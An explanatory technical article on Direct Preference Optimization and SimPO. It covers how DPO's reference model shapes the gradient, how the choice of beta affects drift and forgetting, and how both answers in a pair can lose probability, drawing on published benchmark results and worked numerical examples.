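# How the reference model in DPO limits drift from a fine-tuned model, and what changes when SimPO removes it

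## Fine-tuning, preference training and forgetting

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for the reinforcement learning developers had used for this purpose. During training, DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), short for Simple Preference Optimization, kept the pairs but dropped the reference model.

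DPO and SimPO are preference training methods, applied after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that continues text. SFT then teaches the model to answer prompts, and often to write out its reasoning first. Preference training changes the same network, so the model may lose some of what it learned in SFT.

### The probability of a whole answer

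A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of several hundred tokens that product is far too small to handle comfortably, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and an answer y of three tokens:

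log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Here π stands for the model, which the literature on preference training calls the policy. It is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Suppose an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which sum to −2.30 nats, or a probability of 0.10 for the whole answer. A rise of one nat makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely.

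Length has a large effect on an answer's total log-probability. A 300-token answer in which every token has probability 0.8 totals about −67 nats, although its tokens are, on average, more probable than those of the three-token answer. Averaging over tokens reverses the order, giving −0.22 nats per token for the long answer and −0.77 for the short one. SimPO uses this average, whereas DPO uses the total.

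### Supervised fine-tuning and reasoning chains

In SFT, developers train the model to reproduce example answers, which produces the SFT model. The loss is the same as in pretraining, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, but the data are instructions paired with good responses. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write the update as a gradient in which every token of the example has a weight of 1. The update only raises the log probability of the good answer and has no term that pushes the model away from a bad one.

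If the example answers contain worked steps, known as a reasoning chain, the model learns to produce those steps like any other tokens. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes models trained for formal reasoning whose results a solver can check, and compares ordinary SFT with a version trained on answers only. The average score was 0.585 with ordinary SFT and 0.407 with answers only. The gap was small when a problem had to be solved at least once in four attempts (0.715 against 0.654) and much larger when it had to be solved in all four (0.409 against 0.126). In that setting, the fuller training examples mainly made the model more reliable.

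A later training stage can undo this, because the weights that make a model begin a maths answer with a worked step also help it write recipes and emails. Each update on new data adjusts those shared weights to lower the loss on that data. If the new data contain no reasoning chains, the loss does not rise when the model becomes less likely to produce them, so the model keeps producing them only to the extent that the updates happen not to change this behaviour.

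*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) measured how often two Cantonese models skipped their reasoning after SFT, using four generations on each of 60,850 questions from the SFT data. The 8-billion-parameter model gave no reasoning in 64.5% of generations, and the 30-billion-parameter model gave none in 13.2%. DPO then restored the reasoning at both sizes, using pairs that ranked responses by the quality of their reasoning rather than by their final answer. SFT can therefore damage reasoning, and preference training can restore it when the pairs reward it, so the content of the data matters at least as much as the training stage.

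### Preference pairs and the penalised reward

SFT trains a model on good answers, but its data doesn't include which of two answers is better. Preference pairs add that information. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected by a person or another model.

The older way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, then collected human rankings of model outputs on 33,000 prompts. It used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. The training assumes that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their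 scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the fine-tuned model to produce answers with higher scores.

RLHF does not usually maximise the score alone. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

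where r is the reward, E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model. The constant β sets the price of moving away from it.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, take each possible answer, find the log probability under the policy minus the log probability under the reference model, and average these differences, weighting each answer by its probability under the policy. Imagine a prompt with just two possible answers, one with a reasoning chain and one without. The reference model writes the chain with probability 0.9 and the bare answer with probability 0.1. If training shifts the policy to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is

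0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

If the policy stops writing chains altogether, the divergence is log(1 / 0.1), or 2.30 nats. This is the maximum, because an answer the policy never gives has no weight in the average. With β at 0.1, the penalty for losing the chain completely is 0.23 units of reward. If the reward model scored the bare answer one unit higher, that gain would easily outweigh the penalty. Real prompts have far more than two possible answers, and in practice developers estimate the penalty token by token from the same log-probability differences, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

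Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave three reasons for adding the penalty. First, a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what people ranked, and an unconstrained policy will find text that scores well but reads badly. Second, the penalty keeps the output varied. Third, they relied on it to keep the output coherent and on topic in their style tasks, because they had asked human judges only about style. They expected that training for positive sentiment with no constraint would produce incoherent text. Rafailov and colleagues also mention keeping the policy within the range where the reward model is accurate and preventing collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. These reasons have little to do with preserving skills from earlier training, though coherence is the closest to one.

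The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but β does not fix the distance. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models express during preference training and found that a large β in PPO kept the policy near the reference model, while a smaller β allowed larger shifts. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different divergences, and for some experiments they had to adjust β continually during training to reach a chosen divergence.

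### Drift and forgetting

Drift is any change in the policy's output distribution away from the SFT model's, whereas forgetting is the loss of a measured ability that the model had before the training stage in question. KL divergence measures drift, but forgetting can be detected only by testing the ability itself.

A policy can drift far from the reference model without forgetting anything. Suppose it learns to open every answer with a greeting to which the reference model gave a probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise writes exactly as before. The divergence is log(1000), or about 6.9 nats, on every prompt, but the policy is as good at arithmetic as it was. Now suppose a second policy changes only on maths problems, which make up 2% of prompts, where it drops the chain of reasoning completely. Using the 2.30 nats from the example above, its average divergence over all prompts is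 about 0.05 nats. That is less than a hundredth of the first policy's divergence, yet the second policy may have lost the one skill its developers cared about.

Published results show the same unevenness. Human judges strongly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, but during RLHF the model's scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, which its developers called an "alignment tax". Meng and colleagues tested several preference methods, including DPO and SimPO, and found that general knowledge scores barely changed, while almost every method lowered mathematics scores in at least one setting.

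Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that KL regularisation cannot prevent forgetting between stages, because the preference data differ from the SFT data. The penalty applies to departures from the reference model on prompts in the preference set, so it only indirectly protects skills that those prompts don't use. This argument seems right, but their formal proof covers the opposite order of training, DPO followed by SFT. The proof also shows only that bad cases exist, not how common they are.

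Four benchmarks recur in the measurements of these methods:

- GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems that take several steps to solve, with credit for the correct final number.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects, from school level to professional level.
- IFEval measures whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.
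- Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is the rate at which a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 prompts, after a correction for answer length.

GSM8K is more likely than AlpacaEval 2 or MMLU to show that a model has lost the ability to reason step by step. A model can do well on AlpacaEval 2 by writing answers the judge likes, and it can answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions without writing any steps.

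### The two claims

DPO's reference model is commonly said to limit drift from the abilities the model acquired in SFT. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls it an "anchor" that prevents excessive deviation from initial behaviours. This view has an obvious basis in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of the DPO loss from the penalised objective above, but the derivation does not show that the loss restrains the policy as the explicit penalty does, or that limiting drift protects any particular skill.

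Because SimPO has no reference model, it is claimed to let a model forget the reasoning chains it learned in SFT. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that, without explicit regularisation, a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. But they report that this did not happen in their properly tuned runs and that the measured divergence from the reference model stayed reasonably small, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of large models. *Value Drifts* found smaller shifts in expressed values after SimPO than after DPO, but it did not measure abilities.

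A test of whether SimPO causes more forgetting than DPO should train both methods from the same SFT model on the same preference pairs, with each method properly tuned, and compare how much their GSM8K scores fall. A lower score after SimPO is not enough evidence by itself, because DPO can also lower it.

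## How the reference model enters the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues showed that this objective has an exact solution and used that solution to train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The resulting loss still contains the reference model but has no penalty term.

### From the penalised objective to the loss

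For a single prompt x, the penalised objective is a sum over every possible answer y:

Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

To find the policy that makes this sum as large as possible, divide it by β and move the reward inside the logarithm:

−Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence with a minus sign in front. The only obstacle is that the quantity in square brackets does not add up to 1 over all answers, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, the normalising term Z(x), turns it into one:

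π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The objective then equals log Z(x) minus the KL divergence between π and π*. Z(x) does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. The smaller β is, the less extra reward an answer needs to outweigh the reference model's preference for another. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the reference model writes a reasoning chain with probability 0.9 and a bare answer with probability 0.1. If the bare answer's reward is one unit higher, the best policy still writes the chain 77% of the time with β at 1, but 55% with β at 0.5 and about 0.04% with β at 0.1.

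Rafailov and colleagues then solved the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

So the reward of an answer is β times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that term, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

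Preference pairs remove the problem. Under RLHF's assumption about preferences, known as the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the difference between two log-ratios, and the policy and the reference model can both supply their parts of it by reading the two answers once. Writing y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, call this difference Δ:

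Δ = log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

The model's probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(βΔ), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). DPO puts the policy in training in the place of the unknown π* and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(βΔ)

Regrouping the terms of Δ makes the reference model's part easier to see:

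Δ = [ log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) ] − [ log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) ]

The second bracket never changes during training, because the reference model is frozen. For each pair, it is a fixed number, the reference model's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, in nats. Developers can compute this number for every pair before training and then unload the reference model from memory.

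The β in this loss equals the β of the RLHF penalty only under a convention about the scale of rewards. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) explains that the DPO β is the penalty β divided by a measure of how noisy the annotators' judgements are. The usual derivation sets this measure to 1. For the same penalty β, noisier judgements therefore correspond to a smaller DPO β.

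### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss shows what each pair does to the policy:

∇L = −β · σ(−βΔ) · [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ]

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the log probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The bracket sets the direction of the update. The reference model appears only in the gradient weight σ(−βΔ), which lies between 0 and 1, so the reference model can change the size of a pair's update but can't reverse its direction.

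At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With β at 0.1, if the policy's log-probability margin for the chosen answer over the rejected one rises 10 nats above the reference model's margin, the weight falls to σ(−1), or 0.27. At 30 nats, the weight is σ(−3), or 0.05, and the pair has almost stopped contributing to the gradient. With β at 0.01, the weight at 30 nats is still 0.43.

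| Δ, in nats | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 300 | under 0.001 | 0.05 |

If β is ten times smaller, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios to the reference model has to reach 300 nats instead of 30 before the sigmoid weight in the DPO gradient falls to the same level.

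A 30-nat shift multiplies the odds between the two answers by about ten trillion, but in long answers it takes only a small change per token. If both answers have 300 tokens, an average rise of 0.05 nats per token in the chosen answer and an equal fall in the rejected one is enough. A rise of 0.05 nats makes a token about 5% more likely. Because DPO adds up log probabilities over the whole answer, pairs of long answers can reach the point where the gradient fades after a much smaller change per token than pairs of short ones.

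Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one without any weighting, and the language model degenerated. Without the weight, a pair that the policy has already learned counts as much in the update as one it still gets wrong, throughout training.

### Why the regularisation is implicit

Unlike the reference term in DPO, the explicit KL penalty in RLHF has its own gradient, which points back towards the reference model and opposes the reward's gradient. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the two gradients cancel when the policy writes the reasoning chain 77% of the time. If an overlarge update lowers this to 50%, the penalty's gradient outweighs the reward's, and the next updates raise the percentage again.

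Suppose DPO trains on the same prompt with a single pair that marks the bare answer as chosen. When the policy writes the chain half the time, Δ is 2.2 nats and the weight, with β still at 1, is 0.10. The update is weak but still favours the bare answer, as it does at every value of Δ. The loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the chain's probability approaches zero. Within a pair, the reference model determines where the updates weaken but does not reverse them.

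DPO is derived to have the same optimum as RLHF, and it can reach that optimum if the data include disagreement between raters. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers and 73 prefer the bare one, as a one-point lead in reward predicts. The pair then appears 73 times in one order and 27 times in the other. At βΔ = 1, the 73 copies each have a weight of 0.27 and the 27 reversed copies each have a weight of 0.73, so their gradients cancel. With β at 1, this happens when the policy writes the chain 77% of the time, just as in RLHF. The reversed copies keep the policy from moving further toward the bare answer. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, labeled once, so there is no reversed copy to balance it.

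The survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues describes the KL constraint in DPO as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) is more precise. It describes the explicit KL term in RLHF as an anchor that discourages drift, and locates DPO's anchoring in the gradient weight, which depends on the policy's margin minus the reference model's. Both descriptions are fair if "constraint" is not taken to mean a hard limit on the policy. The weight depends only on the difference between two log-ratios for the answers in each training pair, so it leaves much of the policy's behaviour unconstrained.

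### How weak the constraint can be

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) is the main early study of the reference model's role. The study examines how strongly DPO should constrain the model to stay close to the reference, whether DPO needs that constraint, and whether a better model would make a better reference.

Liu, Liu and Cohan began with two SFT models of about 7 billion parameters: a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of conversations, and Tulu-2-7B, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. They trained both with DPO for three passes over UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different language models scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring answer was the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. They varied β, kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs,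 and scored it on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. They also measured ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

| β | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B: ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu-2-7B: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 0.435 | 8.50 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 0.495 | 9.38 | 0.462 |
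| 0.05 | 13.29 | 0.513 | 9.96 | 0.483 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 0.544 | 10.46 | 0.536 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.605 | 7.86 | 0.605 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 0.704 | degenerate | 0.680 |

Earlier DPO models, including Zephyr and Tulu 2, used a β of 0.1. The best values in these sweeps were five to ten times smaller, and the benefit disappeared not far below them. Tulu-2-7B scored best at 0.02, fell below its own SFT model at 0.01 and degenerated at 0.005. Mistral-7B still worked at 0.005 but had lost almost four points. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B also scored best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001, though its scores in between showed no clear pattern (4.91 at 0.01, 5.52 at 0.005). Differences of a point or less probably mean little, but noise is much less likely to explain the collapses.

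The gradient weight explains the ranking accuracies. Before DPO, both SFT models gave the chosen answer the higher probability in fewer than half the pairs. If the SFT model favours a rejected answer by 40 nats and β is 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05 once the chosen answer has gained 30 nats relative to the rejected one. The policy still favours the rejected answer by 10 nats, but the pair counts as correct under DPO's implicit reward, which measures movement from the reference model. This is why, at β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward ranked 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly, while the policy's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. With β at 0.01, the weight stays high long enough to reverse many more such pairs.

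Beyond a certain point, higher ranking accuracy did not lead to better answers. Both models had their highest ranking accuracy at β = 0.005, but at that setting Mistral-7B had its lowest AlpacaEval score of any DPO run and Tulu-2-7B had stopped working.

To find the cause, Liu, Liu and Cohan compared the log probabilities that the trained policy and the reference model assigned to each token, averaged over the held-out data. DPO generally lowered token probabilities, but a small group of tokens changed far more than the rest, and this group grew as β shrank. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell most, which helps explain why the models trained with a small β wrote longer answers. Some average differences reached −10 nats, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. A loss computed on whole answers does little to prevent such large changes, because one token can have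 little effect on a sum over hundreds.

### Training with no reference, or with a stronger one

Liu, Liu and Cohan tested whether DPO needs a reference model by removing it and changing nothing else in the loss. The implicit reward becomes β · log π(y | x), and the fixed number that the reference model contributed to each pair becomes zero. They proved that this loss corresponds to a different reinforcement learning objective, in which an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible answers, so the bonus discourages the policy from settling on a few answers but doesn't depend on the SFT model's outputs.

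A third version kept a reference but made it ignore the prompt. Its implicit reward compares the policy's probability for an answer with the probability that the SFT model gives the same text when it sees no prompt. Each method used its own best β on Mistral-7B:

| Loss | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 7.57 | 0.435 | 205 |
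| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.605 | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 0.697 | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 0.602 | 389 |

DPO performed better than the policy trained with no reference model, which wrote answers twice as long. That policy also gave the end-of-answer token more extreme probabilities, but these differed less between chosen and rejected answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan concluded that the reference model helps to stabilise behaviour.

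Without the reference model, the best β is 100, which is surprisingly large compared with DPO's 0.01. One suggested explanation is that the larger entropy bonus helps prevent degeneration. The gradient weight offers a more concrete explanation. With β at 100 and no reference, the weight falls to 0.007 once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 0.05 nats. Pairs that the SFT model already ranks correctly therefore have almost no effect on training, and misranked pairs affect it only until their order flips. The large β thus also limits drift, but it does so by stopping each pair's influence at a tie rather than at a set distance from the SFT model.

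The advantage of keeping the reference also depended on tuning. At β = 0.05, DPO scored 13.29, less than half a point above the version with no reference. The choice of β also changes how DPO compares with ORPO, a reference-free method that adds an ordinary SFT term on the chosen answers. ORPO's published score of 14.7 is higher than the 13.42 that Zephyr, trained with DPO at β = 0.1, received in the same study, but lower than DPO's 16.25 at β = 0.01. Comparing against DPO at its default β can give a reference-free method a lead that tuning would remove. None of these tests included SimPO.

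The last set of experiments replaced the reference with a more capable model while the policy still began as the SFT model. The policy and reference then differ from the start, so Δ does not begin at zero. If the stronger model favours the chosen answer by 20 nats more than the policy does, Δ starts at −20 and, with β at 0.1, the weight starts at 0.88. The weight stays high until the policy has nearly caught up. The loss therefore moves the policy towards the reference and does even less to keep it near its SFT model.

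Liu, Liu and Cohan tested two other models as references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. With the Mistral reference, their Mistral-7B model scored 20.25, almost as high as the reference itself and four points higher than with its own SFT model as the reference. With the much stronger Llama 3 reference, it scored only 15.37. Tulu-2-7B did better with the Llama 3 reference, scoring 11.17, slightly above the 10.46 it scored with its own SFT model as the reference. With the Mistral reference, it scored at most 7.85, lower than before DPO, and the model degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less.

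They suggest that a reference must resemble the model in training, since the two Mistral models share a base model and Tulu-2-7B comes from an earlier Llama. That fits the results, but four combinations are too few to establish it, and the resemblance between Llama 3 and Tulu-2-7B is loose because their tokenizers differ. In both successful cases the best β was 1.0, fifty to a hundred times larger than with the SFT reference, so a strong constraint helps when the reference is worth moving toward. β = 1.0 also worked best when they trained Mistral-7B again with its own best DPO checkpoint as the reference, although the score rose only from 16.24 to 16.75.

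The study examines the loss carefully, but its experiments didn't test arithmetic or any other skill the models had before DPO. They show how much constraint DPO needs to produce good chat answers, which may differ from how much it needs to preserve multi-step reasoning.

### What later sweeps of β measured

Kruzhilov found in tests that the KL divergence from the reference model does not rise steadily as β falls. It would if β only controlled drift, but the gradient contains β twice, once inside the weight and once as a multiplier in front. A smaller β keeps the weight high for longer, but it also shrinks every update.

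Including the multiplier β changes the comparison in the worked example. At the start of training, the full factor β · σ(−βΔ) is 0.05 with β at 0.1 and 0.005 with β at 0.01, so the larger β gives the gradient ten times the weight. The factors are equal when Δ reaches about 31 nats, and beyond that the smaller β has the larger factor. The literature may describe β in opposite ways because a larger β has a stronger effect early in training, but that effect fades sooner as Δ grows. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preference data, whereas in the derivation from RLHF a larger β ties the model more closely to the reference model.

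In Kruzhilov's main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on a preference dataset called HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence was 0.54 nats per token with β at 0.01 and rose to 0.83 with β at 0.002, as the usual account predicts. At still smaller values it fell, and with β at 0.0005 the policy hardly left the reference model. Kruzhilov explains the shape by assuming that a pair stops mattering once its push drops below some threshold τ, which stands for noise in the updates, the decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the point where the policy stops:

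Δ = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

When β is no more than twice τ, even the first push is below the threshold, so training has no effect. The final Δ peaks when β is about 4.6 times τ and declines at larger values of β. In this experiment, the peak was at a β of roughly 0.003.

Most developers train with optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each update and so partly offset the multiplier's effect. Kruzhilov still saw weak updates under AdamW on UltraFeedback, but only at very small β. For the values in common use, between about 0.01 and 0.5, it is still reasonable to read a smaller β as allowing more drift, but not as a measurement of drift. The loss curve doesn't measure drift either, because the loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, so a run with half the β and twice the Δ has the same loss. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

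The starting β can matter too. *The Viscosity of Logic* compared training paths that ended at the same β and found different final results on fixed capability tests. Readers therefore cannot infer from the final β alone how far a model moved from the reference model or which capabilities it kept.

Studies that directly measured KL divergence agree that some drift helps and too much hurts. On the sentiment task in the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues varied β from 0.05 to 5 and found that DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, with DPO and two related losses. Models of every size over-optimised, meaning that moving further from the reference model eventually made their answers worse even as they fitted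 the preference data more closely. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained models at four values of β, from 0.5 to 0.01, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and also found that performance rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan shows the same pattern across values of β rather than measured KL divergence.

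The hump describes overall answer quality, but particular abilities may not follow it. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and values of β. They scored the results on four chat benchmarks and seven fixed tests, including GSM8K and IFEval. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a judge would prefer the best setting to the worst in an estimated 84.5% of chat comparisons. The worst settings scored below the SFT model. Every setting used the same kind of reference model, so having one in the loss does not by itself protect what SFT achieved.

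The settings ranked similarly across the chat benchmarks, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. Rankings on the fixed tests were barely correlated (−0.10 to 0.27), so a setting that suited one ability often did not suit another. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings for chat and for the fixed tests both used a β of 0.01 and differed only in learning rate, which was five times higher for the fixed tests. At least at that size, gentler training was not better for the fixed tests as a group.

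Mahadik and colleagues also found that loss on held-out pairs did not reliably predict benchmark results. Even with β held constant, the rank correlation between this loss and overall scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Liu, Liu and Cohan used this loss to choose their checkpoints, so some of their scores may be lower than the best scores possible with the same β.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) has the clearest report of forgetting in these sweeps. It compared 16 DPO settings for customer-service agents, with different values of β, learning rate and number of steps. One setting improved results on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another overfitted, and its banking score fell to 0.01. A third caused what the paper calls catastrophic forgetting on the airline and retail tasks. The log-ratio of the chosen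 answer alone was more useful for selecting a checkpoint than the size of Δ, because a policy could have a large Δ and still give correct answers a lower probability than the reference model did.

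## What the DPO loss leaves unconstrained

The reference model in the DPO loss does not guarantee that the trained model's KL divergence from it stays small. The loss depends only on Δ, which can grow without limit if raters never disagree, and has no term for answers outside the preference pairs.

### When both answers become less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen answer's log-ratio to +15 nats and lowered the rejected one's to −15. Their difference, Δ, is 30 and the loss is 0.049. Log-ratios of −5 and −35 give the same Δ and the same loss, but the chosen answer is then about 150 times less likely than under the reference model.

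A policy's probabilities sum to 1, so whatever these two answers lose must go to other answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, whatever the chosen answer's probability is. These numbers leave 0.5 for all other answers, and the three policies below the reference model in this table have the same Δ of 3.0 nats:

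| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chosen answer rises | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.19, in the same proportions as before | 0.35 |
| Both fall | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.96, in the same proportions as before | 0.53 |
| Both fall | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.96, nearly all on one answer with a reference probability of one in a million | 13.1 |

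The DPO gradient pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, so it may seem odd that both can fall. They fall together because the same weights produce both answers. After a small update on one pair, the chosen answer's log probability changes in proportion to

‖∇log π(y_w | x)‖² − ⟨ ∇log π(y_w | x), ∇log π(y_l | x) ⟩

The first term comes from pushing the chosen answer up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. If the second term is larger, the chosen answer becomes less likely. This can happen only if the two answers' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger.

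Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement: the loss falls during training, but so does the average log probability of the chosen answers. Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the preceding SFT. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used prompts that state an opinion and ask the model to agree or disagree in a single token. They gave three models one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives averages over ten prompts, at the largest fall during training:

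| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also several forms of "Yes" |

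The first case is harmless because another spelling of "yes" means the same thing. In the last case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes". Razin and colleagues saw similar results in base models without SFT.

They explain the reversal through the vectors that a model uses to score tokens. In an invented example, each token has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for plainness: "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts its internal state along the difference between their vectors, which is (1, 1). Each token's score changes by the inner product of its vector with that shift, so the score for "Never" falls by 2, "No" is unchanged and "Yes" rises by 2. The two negative answers share most of their meaning, which cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder happens to point toward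 agreement.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. With H_w and H_l as the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

⟨ H_w, H_l ⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

This score has the same form as the gradient expression above with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen answer's probability. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers' log probabilities rose in low-scoring subsets and fell further as the subset's score increased. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

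Pal and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported falling chosen likelihoods and suggested that pairs with few differences in wording caused them. Razin and colleagues tested this by ranking the same data by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and found that it did not predict the falls. Pairs that differ by only a token or two, as corrected maths solutions may, could still cause the effect, but overlap in wording is a poor general predictor of it.

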